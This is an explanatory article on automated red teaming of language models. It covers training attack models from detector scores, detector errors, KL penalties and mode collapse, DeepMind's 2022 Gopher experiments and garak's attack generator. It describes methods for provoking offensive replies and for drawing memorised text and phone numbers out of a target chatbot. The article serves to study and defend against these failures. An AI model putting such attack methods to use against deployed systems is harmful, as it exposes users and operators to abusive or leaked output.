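# Training an attack model from a detector's judgements on a target model

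## What the pipeline consists of

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from warfare and is common in computer security. Developers now also use it for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A tester types prompts and looks for replies that the model should not have given, such as an insult, a private phone number or help with a crime. Automated red teaming uses software to do part of this work. The simplest tools send a fixed list of prompts and check the replies. More elaborate ones train a second language model, the attack model, to write new prompts, using an automatic check on the replies to provide the training signal.

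People automate testing because hand-written tests are few, expensive and soon out of date. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work because the expense of paying people to write test cases limits the number and variety of cases. The hand-written collection they used for comparison held 2,598 opening questions, while their own model produced half a million. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an internal attack model, describes the company's human exercises as slow to design and run, and as producing too few successful attacks to train a model on.

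A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful as it ages. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open-source scanner of the same name, describes how developers learn to fix the problems that the set contains, and how the set, once it is on the web, may end up in the training data of the models it should test. Scores keep rising while fewer of the prompts resemble what people really type.

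### Once around the loop

The attack model writes a prompt, and the target (the model or application under test) replies. A detector (any automatic test for the failure in question) scores the reply, often with 1 for a failure and 0 for none. Software then stores the prompt, the reply and the score, or turns the score into a training signal for the attack model, and the next round begins.

In the notation of Perez and colleagues, the attack model is a probability distribution p_r(x) over prompts x, the target is a distribution p_t(y | x) over replies y to a given prompt, and the detector is a function r(x, y). Their scheme only sends text to the target and the detector and reads back text or a number, so it also works on a model that the tester can reach only as an online service. Some versions hold a conversation instead of sending single prompts. In garak, the attack model receives the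 target's last reply as input and writes the next message, for a fixed number of turns or until the target starts repeating itself.

A hit is a reply that the detector marks as a failure, even if the detector is wrong, and the hit log stores these replies with their prompts. A scan can generate tens of thousands of outputs, according to the garak documentation page *Understanding detectors*, and Derczynski and colleagues mention a single run whose hit log had 11,426 entries. With this many replies, the detector's verdict is often the only one a reply gets.

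A harmless example shows how much depends on the detector. A shop that sells kettles has a chat assistant on its website, with the instruction never to recommend a rival brand called Birchway. The shop's testers want to know whether customers can talk the assistant into doing so anyway. Their detector returns 1 if a reply contains the word "Birchway" and 0 if it doesn't. The attack model first asks which kettle is easiest to clean. The assistant recommends one of the shop's own, and the detector returns 0. The attack model then asks whether Birchway kettles are worth the extra money. The assistant replies that it cannot recommend Birchway products but would be glad to help with the shop's own range. The detector returns 1 because the reply contains "Birchway", even though the assistant followed its instruction.

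That is the behaviour the shop wanted. The detector still returns 1, because the name is in the text, and the exchange goes into the hit log. This is a false win, meaning that the attack model gets credit for a failure that did not occur. If training follows, the attack model becomes more likely to ask questions that mention Birchway, whether or not any of them ever produces a recommendation. The detector can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the assistant had praised "the other big kettle maker, the one with the green logo", the detector would have returned 0 for a real failure.

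Real logs contain similar entries. Derczynski and colleagues print one in which a model completes a sentence with an ethnic nickname for a politician, then explains that many people find the term derogatory. The detector found the nickname and scored a hit. This case is less clear than the kettle shop's because the model did produce the word, and whether that is a failure depends on the operator's policy on quoting such words.

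Most chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeat each attack many times and estimate what they call its discoverability, the expected success of that one attack. The attack success rate also depends on whether it is counted per reply or per prompt. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of a prompt that succeeds on one reply in five. The rate is 20% if counted per reply, but 100% if counted per prompt with five tries allowed. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the per-prompt rate.

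### What each kind of detector has to go on

The three kinds of detector are string matches, trained classifiers and language models acting as judges. Researchers often combine them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found classifiers in 39, judges in 35 and lists of refusal phrases in 14.

A string match searches the reply for particular words. The kettle shop's detector scores a hit when a word is present. Many others score a hit when words are absent. One of garak's detectors, for example, looks for a list of stock refusal phrases and scores a hit if it finds none, on the assumption that a model that did not refuse must have complied. String matching is attractive because it is free, takes almost no time and gives the same result on every run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the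 behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it to check about 215,000 replies against a list of 30 phrases.

Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases ignores their meaning. It counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and added that the story was false. The reply contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword match counted it as a successful attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared keyword matching with a language-model judge on 100 human-labelled prompts and replies. Keyword matching wrongly flagged 53.2% of the replies that were not failures, compared with 4.8% for the judge. Both missed 13.2% of the real failures.

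A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text belongs to a category, such as toxic language or refusals. It can recognise wording that isn't on any list, but it is limited by the categories in its training data and by how much of the exchange it receives as input. Wan and colleagues compared several detectors, including OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores the reply without the request. For one target, it flagged 34 replies that human labellers had not counted as failures. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The false win in the kettle shop example was the same kind of error, made by a much simpler detector. The moderation classifier also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation.

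In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) points out a more basic mismatch: a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be polite. A classifier whose input includes a description of the forbidden behaviour avoids some of this. One such classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, agreed with human labels on 88.3% of the replies in one of Mu's data sets. It did worse in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, where it missed 21 of 48 labelled successes, many of them fake news or fake reviews.

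A judge is a language model that assesses the reply against written criteria. garak has one judge that decides whether the target refused and another that decides whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the goal, so a bare "Sure" does not count as a success. For the kettle shop, the criterion could be "Does this reply recommend a rival brand?", and a competent judge would return 0 for the polite refusal. Each judgement requires running a language model, and the result also depends on how the criteria are worded.

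That dependence is large. Wan and colleagues applied eight detectors to the same 1,040 replies, and the closest to the human labels was a judge with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no verdict. Its agreement with the labels was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the moderation classifier reached 0.21. Another judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% if a rating of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. One person produced all the human labels, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Mu tested five judging procedures with the same underlying model. Splitting the request into smaller questions scored 92.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both false hits and misses, compared with 81.2% for asking for a single overall verdict. The data set came from the same work as the winning procedure and might have favoured it,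 but the procedure also came first on a rival group's data set.

A detector that rarely flags harmless replies can still miss many real failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated setup of three evaluators against 600 human labels. The setup wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real failures overall and a third of those in biology.

All of these detectors read text, which may be the wrong evidence to check when the target is an agent that can act. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that a reply that seems to comply does not prove that the action took place. An action may also leave no trace in the reply. If the kettle shop's assistant could place orders, the testers would do better to check the order book. *LITMUS* (2026) took a similar approach with agents that operate a computer, comparing snapshots of the machine's state with patterns set in advance.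 Over 351 cases, this method agreed with human labels slightly better than judging the dialogue did (0.960 against 0.918, on the same agreement scale as above).

### Two ways to learn from a score

The simpler way to train an attack model is to fine-tune it on the prompts in the hit log and discard the rest. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This procedure is generally called rejection sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as generating candidates, filtering them by score and fine-tuning on the best with the ordinary training objective. For an attack model, this means raising the sum of log p_r(x) over the prompts x that scored a hit.

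Reinforcement learning uses every score. The attack model writes a batch of prompts, the detector gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over the prompts it writes and the replies they get. A common technique subtracts the batch's average reward from each prompt's reward and uses the difference as that prompt's weight in training. Suppose the kettle shop's attack model writes ten questions, of which two score 1 and eight score 0. The average is 0.2, so each hit gets a weight of +0.8 and each miss a weight of −0.2. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely, and the changed model writes the next batch.

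If the average were not subtracted, the misses would have a weight of zero, and the update would be the same as fine-tuning on the two hits. In practice, the two methods differ in whether failures count against a prompt and whether new prompts keep coming from the updated model.

Ignoring failures keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the log-probability of an unwanted prompt can fall without limit, so training on negative examples can ruin the model, and dropping them gives the objective an upper bound. A model trained on a fixed pool of hits can overfit, learning those particular examples instead of what they have in common. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) contrasts this with training on fresh samples from the updated model, which are unlimited in supply and pass the filter more often. However, someone can read a stored hit log and delete the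 false wins before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning a false win changes the model straight away.

Whether fine-tuning on successful attacks or reinforcement learning works better is partly an empirical question. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found training on positive samples alone competitive with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but they tested reasoning problems, not attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) favours reinforcement learning for attacks on a browser agent, because success may come only after many steps and the attack model should learn from failed attempts. The post also treats a pass or fail alone as too little feedback, so OpenAI's attack model can try a draft on a simulated target and read a full trace of what the target did before committing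 to a final version. The two methods also work well together. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned on successful attacks first, then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

### Three reasons to run it

A team may run this loop to test a target, to collect data for repairing it, or to produce a stronger attack model. These purposes are easy to confuse because the prompts and scores look the same in each case.

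Testing ends with a report about the target. The kettle shop would want a list of the different questions that led to a recommendation, and someone to read it. Derczynski and colleagues have this use in mind when they say their tool is for exploration and that treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless. They add that a target without a policy has no failures to find, so the shop has to set its instruction before the test.

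Repair changes the target, usually through adversarial training, which trains the target on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This training needs a good reply to each attack, but a hit log holds only the prompt and the bad reply. False wins do a different kind of damage here than in a report, because they could teach the shop's assistant never to say "Birchway", even when declining. OpenAI used its attack model to generate prompt injections for the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. Repair can also change the safeguards around a model instead of the model itself. OpenAI also learned from attacks on the browser agent how to improve monitoring and other safeguards around it.

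When the aim is a stronger attacker, the product is the attack model itself, which can be very expensive to train. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training OpenAI's attack model took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent production models. Such a model can then be used for testing and repair, but a high reward does not show that it will be good at either. An attack model that has found one question about Birchway that reliably works can earn full reward by repeating it, which gives the shop only one finding and the assistant only one attack to learn from.

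## The first attack models trained from a classifier's scores (2022)

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced an experiment that ran this whole loop on one chatbot. They compared four ways of producing questions, ranging from simply asking a language model for them to training it by reinforcement learning. Each successive method drew offensive replies more often, but its questions were more alike. The most successful attack model asked about invisibility in most of its questions.

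### The chatbot, the attack model and the classifier

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot based on DeepMind's language model Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and had only learned to continue text. To make it act as a chatbot, DeepMind began every conversation with a hand-written introduction and a sample dialogue that presented Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive. Current chatbots go through much more safety training, so the success rates below are weak evidence about them.

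The attack model was also Gopher, with a different introductory prompt. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that when a model attacks itself, the attacker automatically has the same abilities and knowledge as the target. In one example from Perez and colleagues, the attack model asked for a particular organisation's email address, which the target had memorised.

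The detector was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data set, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimates the probability r that a reply is offensive, and a reply with an r of 0.5 or more counts as a hit. Its accuracy on that data set was 84.5%. The researchers also tried classifiers that ignore the rest of the conversation, such as Google's Perspective API, and found them inaccurate.

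### Four ways to produce questions

Zero-shot generation needs no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the first entry. They repeated this until they had half a million different questions, mostly small talk about work, family and hobbies. The classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive, and the researchers could then use the questions that led to those replies to find more.

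The second method, stochastic few-shot generation, adds five of the zero-shot questions to the list before Gopher continues it. The software picks each example with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the score of the reply to that question. T, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The researchers set it to 0.1, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it would have been only about twice as likely. The method raised the share of offensive replies to 7.7% without changing Gopher's parameters.

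In the third method, the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on 90% of the zero-shot hits and kept the rest to check its progress. They trained on each example only once so that the model would not memorise the examples and lose variety. The resulting attack model got offensive replies 8.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the few-shot method.

Reinforcement learning then started from this fine-tuned model. Irving told Filan that his team reused its software for training models on human preferences, with almost no changes. The classifier's score replaced the reward from a model that imitates human judgement.

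### The reward

The reward for a question was −log(1 − r), using the natural logarithm. A reply with a probability r of 0.5 gave a reward of 0.69, one with 0.9 gave 2.30, and one with 0.99 gave 4.61, so raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 doubled the reward. An output without a question mark got a reward of −3, which kept the attack model writing questions.

Using the logarithm changes which questions get the most reward. Suppose one question always gets a reply that scores 0.5, while another gets replies that score 0.99 half of the time and 0.01 the other half. Both have an average score of 0.5, but the first gets a reward of 0.69 and the second gets an average reward of 2.31. The attack model therefore learns to prefer questions that sometimes provoke a blatant insult over questions that always provoke a borderline remark. If the classifier is very confident that a harmless reply is offensive, the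 attack model still gets the highest reward.

### The penalty for drifting

With this reward alone, the best strategy is to find the highest-scoring question and ask only that. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this follows from the objective itself. A model that maximises expected reward gains nothing by giving any probability to the second-best output. Better exploration or a perfect reward wouldn't change this, so an attack model would tend to repeat itself even if its detector never made a mistake.

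Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is the average of log(p_r(x)/p_0(x)) over the questions x that the attack model writes, where p_r(x) is the attack model's probability of writing x and p_0(x) is the starting model's. It is zero if the two models are the same and grows as the attack model concentrates on questions that the starting model rarely wrote.

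*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the penalty from the reward. Each output loses β log(p_r(x)/p_0(x)), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the attack model writes a question 100 times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is 4.61. With a β of 1, the deduction cancels out the reward for an r of 0.99. With a β of 0.1, the deduction is only 0.46, so the question keeps most of that reward.

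Korbak and colleagues also derive that the best attack model under this penalty writes each question x with a probability proportional to p_0(x) exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the question's reward. It keeps the starting model's variety but favours questions with higher rewards. The few-shot method picks its examples with a weight of the same form, with T in place of β.

The formula also shows why the weight β matters so much. If the starting model writes two questions equally often, and their rewards are 4.61 and 2.30, the ideal attack model writes the higher-reward question 10 times as often as the other when β is 1. The ratio rises to 100 when β is 0.5 and to ten billion when β is 0.1, at which point the other question has practically disappeared.

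A large weight is also a problem, because it keeps the attack model close to a starting model that rarely succeeds. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write text with a positive tone, letting it drift further from the starting model increased the reward but made the writing less natural. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in mathematical reasoning, where a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty is most useful when the starting model is already capable, and can hold back a weak one.

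### How the researchers measured repetition

The hit rate cannot reveal this kind of collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model can score well by itself, so the problem shows up only when many outputs are compared. Perez and colleagues compared outputs using Self-BLEU, a measure that *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced for testing text generators.

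BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. It was designed for machine translation, with human translations as the references. Self-BLEU compares each of a model's outputs against all the others and averages the scores. A higher average means more repetition across the outputs.

In the kettle shop, "Is a Birchway kettle worth the extra money?" and "Is a Birchway toaster worth the extra money?" would get a high Self-BLEU score because they share most of their wording. "Should I pay more for the one with the green logo?" asks much the same thing as the first question, but that pair would get a low score because the two questions share hardly any wording.

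Comparing every text with every other one is impractical for large collections, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes. Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each method, compared each question with a sample of 1,000 others from the same method, and recorded the highest BLEU score. The table below gives their results for the 280-billion-parameter attack model. The symbol α is the KL penalty's share of the training objective, and the reward makes up the rest.

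| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning on hits | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
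| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

Lowering the penalty α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of offensive replies, but the share of unique three-word sequences fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most were variations on what someone would do if nobody could see them. The idea had already appeared in successful zero-shot questions, and reinforcement learning led the attack model to repeat it. It exposed a real weakness, since in examples printed in the paper the chatbot said it would use invisibility to spy on people or get away with things.

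The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions earlier findings that Self-BLEU can be poor at detecting mode collapse. Perez and colleagues checked it against three other measures, and all of them ranked the large model's methods in the same order. But those measures also count words or word sequences, so an attack model that kept asking the same thing in new words could still score as diverse. The KL penalty did not solve the problem of repetition. Researchers have since tried many other remedies, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still describes the problem as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

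### Comparison with questions written by people

The human-written questions came from the same Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data set as the classifier's training examples. The questions produced by reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty were slightly better than the human ones at provoking offensive replies, and slightly more repetitive. The fine-tuned model's questions were worse than the human ones on both measures. The model was useful mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

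A much smaller attack model did well without any training. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and lowered the temperature to favour successful examples more strongly. At the lowest temperature, 13.4% of the replies were offensive, almost as many as for the reinforcement learning model with the strongest penalty. The small model's questions were also more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7 compared with 51.8. On these measures, a tester who wanted varied hits would have done better with the small model and well-chosen examples. However, 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive, about the same share as in the human collection.

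An insult in reply to an insult is a different failure from an insult in reply to an ordinary question. In both the human-written and the zero-shot sets, 3.1% of questions were inoffensive but still got an offensive reply. The human-written questions got offensive replies more often overall only because so many of them were offensive themselves. The zero-shot questions were therefore just as good at finding the failures that matter most for a chatbot that will mostly talk to polite customers.

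The two sources also revealed different problems. The researchers listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most strongly associated with offensiveness, and 37 of them never appeared in the human data set. The replies also pointed to possible fixes. One offensive joke occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text, so developers could remove it before training the next model. Many other flagged replies came from questions with a dubious premise that the chatbot accepted, and the researchers suggested adding examples in which a speaker rejects the premise.

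### Looking for other failures

The researchers could use the same method to look for other failures by changing the detector. To find leaked training data, they checked whether each reply contained 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training text. The half a million zero-shot questions produced 1,709 such replies. In 821 of these, the passage appeared only once in the training text, so a model can repeat a passage without training on it many times.

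To look for personal information, the researchers changed the zero-shot introduction to ask for questions about phone numbers, and used a simple pattern match as the detector. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Some of these were real helpline or hospital numbers that the chatbot gave in the wrong context, for example as its own number. A similar search for home addresses found only one, which seemed to be made up.

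The researchers also let the attack model hold conversations of up to 16 turns. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversations went on, and a chatbot that had already been offensive was more likely to be offensive again. They concluded that an operator should end an offensive conversation as early as possible.

### What the authors said about their classifier

Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. If a classifier produces many false hits, they recommend using it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider missed failures worse, because nobody will look at a reply that the classifier has passed. Lowering the threshold for a hit reduces missed failures but creates more false hits.

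Irving made a similar argument when Filan asked him whether the method depends on a good classifier. He said it only needs one that misses few failures, because people can check what it flags afterwards. In later work, his team used these human checks to train the classifier further and repeated the process. Relying on later checks works when the classifier filters outputs for a human reader, but reinforcement learning uses the scores before anyone has checked them.

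The researchers found a bias in their own classifier. It labelled 3.5 times as many of the attack model's questions offensive as it did the chatbot's replies. In the classifier's training data, a person always spoke first, so the person's provocations were always in odd-numbered turns, and the classifier learned to associate those turns with offensive text. When the researchers added "Hello" to the start of each conversation, which moved the question to the second turn, the share of questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. They noticed the bias because they scored the questions as well as the replies.

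The attack model also has biases. It writes about some topics and groups of people more often than others, which is one reason the researchers generated so many questions. They advise testers to look at small groups of failures too, because a problem that is rare among the generated questions may be common among real users.

### A replication with small public models

Gopher was not publicly available, so few other researchers could have repeated the experiment with it. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) tried the four methods with much smaller public models. Their attack model was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and their target was the chatbot BlenderBot. They also combined the methods in a new way by fine-tuning on hits from few-shot generation as well as zero-shot hits.

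In this experiment, the choice of fine-tuning examples mattered far more than whether reinforcement learning followed. Zero-shot questions got offensive replies 1.67% of the time. Fine-tuning on the zero-shot hits raised this to 3.71%, and reinforcement learning only brought it to 4.15%. The few-shot questions started at 14.7%. Fine-tuning on their hits raised this to 42.05%, and reinforcement learning from that model reached 68.91%.

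The most successful model had also collapsed, with one sexual word appearing in 83% of its lines. Srivastava and colleagues had already seen such words frequently in the few-shot questions they later trained on. The repetition seems to have started with the choice of examples, and training made it worse. They warn that a model like this is little use for finding other failures, such as racial prejudice or gender bias. The model's Self-BLEU was 59.48, well below the 84.4 of the model that kept asking about invisibility. The two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but this suggests that a very narrow attack model can still have a moderate Self-BLEU.

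The attack model also worked on chatbots that were not used in its training. Its questions got offensive replies 74.49% of the time from a second chatbot and 44.90% from a third. However, the classifier in this replication was trained on the same Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data set as DeepMind's, so the two experiments may share some mistakes about what counts as offensive.

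## garak: turning detector hits into fine-tuning data (2023 to 2024)

The attack generator in the open-source scanner garak learns from past hits by fine-tuning alone, without the reinforcement learning that DeepMind added in 2022. Leon Derczynski released garak in 2023, and the chip company NVIDIA now maintains it. The scanner consists mainly of probes, each of which tests for one kind of failure. Most probes work through a fixed list of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues added the attack generator, a module called atkgen, because a fixed list covers only a small part of what people might type.

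They considered Perez and colleagues' method hard to reproduce and looked for the simplest approach that might work. They used existing conversations between people and a chatbot instead of generating questions, selected those in which the chatbot became abusive, and fine-tuned a small language model to write the people's messages.

### From recorded conversations to training pairs

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had published the conversations in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In each one, a person and a chatbot take turns, and the person tries to get a harmful reply.

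garak's *Responsive auto-prompt*, a page of the user guide, explains how these conversations become training data. A toxicity classifier checks the chatbot's replies, and the software keeps the conversations in which it finds a toxic one. It then splits each conversation into pairs, made up of a chatbot reply and the message that the person wrote next. The reply is the input, and the person's message is the output that the attack model learns to write. An opening message has no reply before it, so its input is empty. The software leaves out the toxic reply itself, because the attack model should learn to provoke such replies, not to write them.

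The kettle shop could do the same with its own chat records and a detector for recommendations of Birchway. In one four-turn conversation, a customer asks which kettle is easiest to clean, and the assistant suggests the shop's glass kettle. The customer then mentions that her sister prefers Birchway and asks if her sister is right. The assistant agrees and says a Birchway kettle would be the better buy. This is a real failure, and the conversation produces two training pairs.

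| Input | Output to learn |
|---|---|
| (empty) | "Which kettle is easiest to clean?" |
| "Our glass kettle, because the lid comes off." | "My sister prefers Birchway. Is she right?" |

The recommendation of Birchway is in neither pair. Its only role was to get the conversation selected.

Let b_i be the person's i-th message and a_i the chatbot reply just before it, with a_1 empty. Fine-tuning raises the sum of log p_r(b_i | a_i) over all pairs from the selected conversations, where p_r(b_i | a_i) is the probability that the attack model writes b_i after receiving a_i. garak's attack model learns to react to a reply from the target, whereas the attack model in the single-question experiments of 2022 wrote its questions without seeing any.

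The probe uses the same format. It first gives the attack model an empty input to get an opening message, and the conversation then runs for up to five messages from each side. According to garak's reference documentation, the probe keeps only the first sentence of each message by default. The conversation continues even if the attack model writes nothing.

### Which message caused the failure

A failure late in a conversation may have several causes. garak's procedure does not separate them and gives every message in a selected conversation the same credit. In the kettle shop example, the question about cleaning had nothing to do with the recommendation, but it counts as much as the question about the sister. After training on many such examples, the attack model would open most conversations with an ordinary shopping question.

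The shop could instead give credit only to the last message before the failure. In the formula, this means multiplying each term by a weight of 1 for the last message and 0 for the others. garak gives every message a weight of 1. Crediting only the last message would work well for this conversation, because it would drop the question about cleaning.

Training on only the last message would work badly when a customer first persuades the assistant to compare all brands fairly and then asks which kettle to buy. The attack model would learn the question without the earlier persuasion that made it work. Every customer asks that question, and on its own it would probably get a recommendation for one of the shop's kettles. Earlier turns also mattered in the longer conversations that Perez and colleagues tested.

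If the testers can still query the target, they can measure a message's contribution by replaying the conversation many times both with and without it and comparing how often the failure occurs. This takes many more queries, and removing a message can change the replies that follow, so that the customer's next message no longer makes sense. Testers working from a public collection of old conversations may not have access to the original chatbot.

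Equal credit also gives longer conversations more influence on the attack model. A person who needed eight messages to get a toxic reply contributes eight training pairs, compared with one pair from someone who needed a single message.

Better credit assignment would have a limited benefit, because the attack model's only input is the target's last reply. The model can learn that a certain message often follows a certain kind of reply, but its input doesn't include earlier turns, such as one where the assistant agreed to compare all brands.

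### How the published program selects conversations

The appendix of the garak paper includes the short program that selects the conversations, which differs slightly from the description in the text. The program has the classifier label all of the chatbot's replies but uses only the first label. It keeps the whole conversation if the first reply is toxic and drops it otherwise, even if a later reply is toxic. It also drops the conversation if the classifier stops with an error.

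This program would have dropped the kettle shop's conversation because the assistant's first reply recommended the shop's own glass kettle. If the assistant had recommended Birchway straight away, the program would have kept the conversation and written two pairs, with that recommendation as the input of the second pair. According to the text, the software should leave out that reply, but the program leaves out the last reply in the conversation, whether or not it is toxic.

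Under this rule, a conversation is selected for a failure in the first reply, which only the opening message can have caused. The program still includes everything the person wrote afterwards, so the attack model also learns from messages that played no part in that failure. Some of them may have provoked further toxic replies, but the program doesn't check.

It is unclear whether the published attack model was affected. The program saves its output to one file, but the training command printed after it reads a file with a different name and format. There was probably another step in between, and Derczynski and colleagues may not have used the printed version of the program. If they did, their attack model learned only from conversations that started with a toxic reply, and its training data left out attempts that began harmlessly and succeeded later.

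### Results from 2024

Derczynski and colleagues tested the attack model on seven targets. The classifier that had selected the training data also scored the replies, and any reply scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the results for six targets. OPT is a Meta language model, used here in its 6.7-billion-parameter version, and Vicuna is a chatbot that academic researchers built on another Meta model.

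| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The seventh target, a chat model advertised as uncensored, gave toxic replies 5.7% of the time. All seven models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

The paper's text gives the size of this test as 10 conversations between the attack model and each target, with five replies in each, but the table's caption gives 20 conversations. Neither number fits the results. Ten conversations would produce 50 replies, so every percentage would be an even whole number, and none of the seven is. Twenty would produce 100 replies and only whole percentages, but just GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 have them. A total of 105 replies would produce all of the figures except GPT-2's.

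The test was small, whatever the exact number of replies. If there were about 100 per target, GPT-3.5 gave one toxic reply and GPT-4 gave three. That difference could easily be chance, so the table is no evidence that GPT-4 was easier to provoke. The gap between OPT and the chat models is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

The test also had no untrained attack model for comparison. Perez and colleagues could show the effect of fine-tuning because they had measured the zero-shot questions first. Derczynski and colleagues did not report how often GPT-2 gets toxic replies without fine-tuning, or how often the human messages get them from the same targets. OPT and the original GPT-2 continue whatever text they receive, so almost any hostile message might have led to a hostile continuation. The results support the paper's claim that its attack model can provoke toxic replies from many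 models, but they cannot show how much of this was due to the training.

Many of the attack model's messages were toxic themselves. The AI company Cohere offers its models through an online service, which rejected so many of the messages that Derczynski and colleagues could not complete the test. This is a good result for a company testing its finished chatbot, because the service's filter is part of the chatbot's protection. But it doesn't show how the model would have replied without the filter, or how either the filter or the model would handle a polite message that provokes an insult, a kind of failure that Perez and colleagues counted separately.

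### Stale data and the hit log

Training data for an attack model can go out of date, just as a fixed set of prompts can. Derczynski and colleagues call Anthropic's public conversations somewhat stale because many developers have already used them to make their models safer. An attack model that imitates these conversations will tend to write the messages that newer targets resist best. The low rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are consistent with this, although safety training on different data could also explain them.

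Their solution is to collect new data from garak's own scans. Each scan saves a hit log on the user's computer. A prompt that made one model fail may also work on others, so the user can add it to the training data and fine-tune the attack model again. The next scan uses the updated attack model and produces a new hit log. Unlike the conversations from 2022, each hit comes with evidence that the prompt worked on a model someone is testing now.

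Getting enough hits of the right kind is difficult. At the rate measured for GPT-3.5, the attack model gets about one hit per 100 replies. It would produce the least new data on well-defended targets, where new data is most needed. Its hits are also messages it can already write. Retraining on them makes it write them more often, but new ideas have to come from people or other probes.

The other probes produce many hits, but mostly for failures other than toxicity. The sample hit log of Derczynski and colleagues has thousands of entries from a scan of a version of GPT-3.5, the model family that had given so few toxic replies. In one of the entries they print, the model wrongly denies that 7,253 is prime. In another, it decodes a scrambled line of text. Both findings are useful, but neither prompt would help train an attack model for toxicity.

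A user can sort the entries, because each one records the goal of the probe and the detector that scored it. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, which explains how to import hit logs into a program that tracks security problems, lists these fields for recent versions of garak. It also notes that many of the detectors only match words and give every hit a score of 1. Those scores cannot help the user choose the best hits for training. In contrast, Perez and colleagues could favour the highest-scoring questions because their classifier gave a probability.

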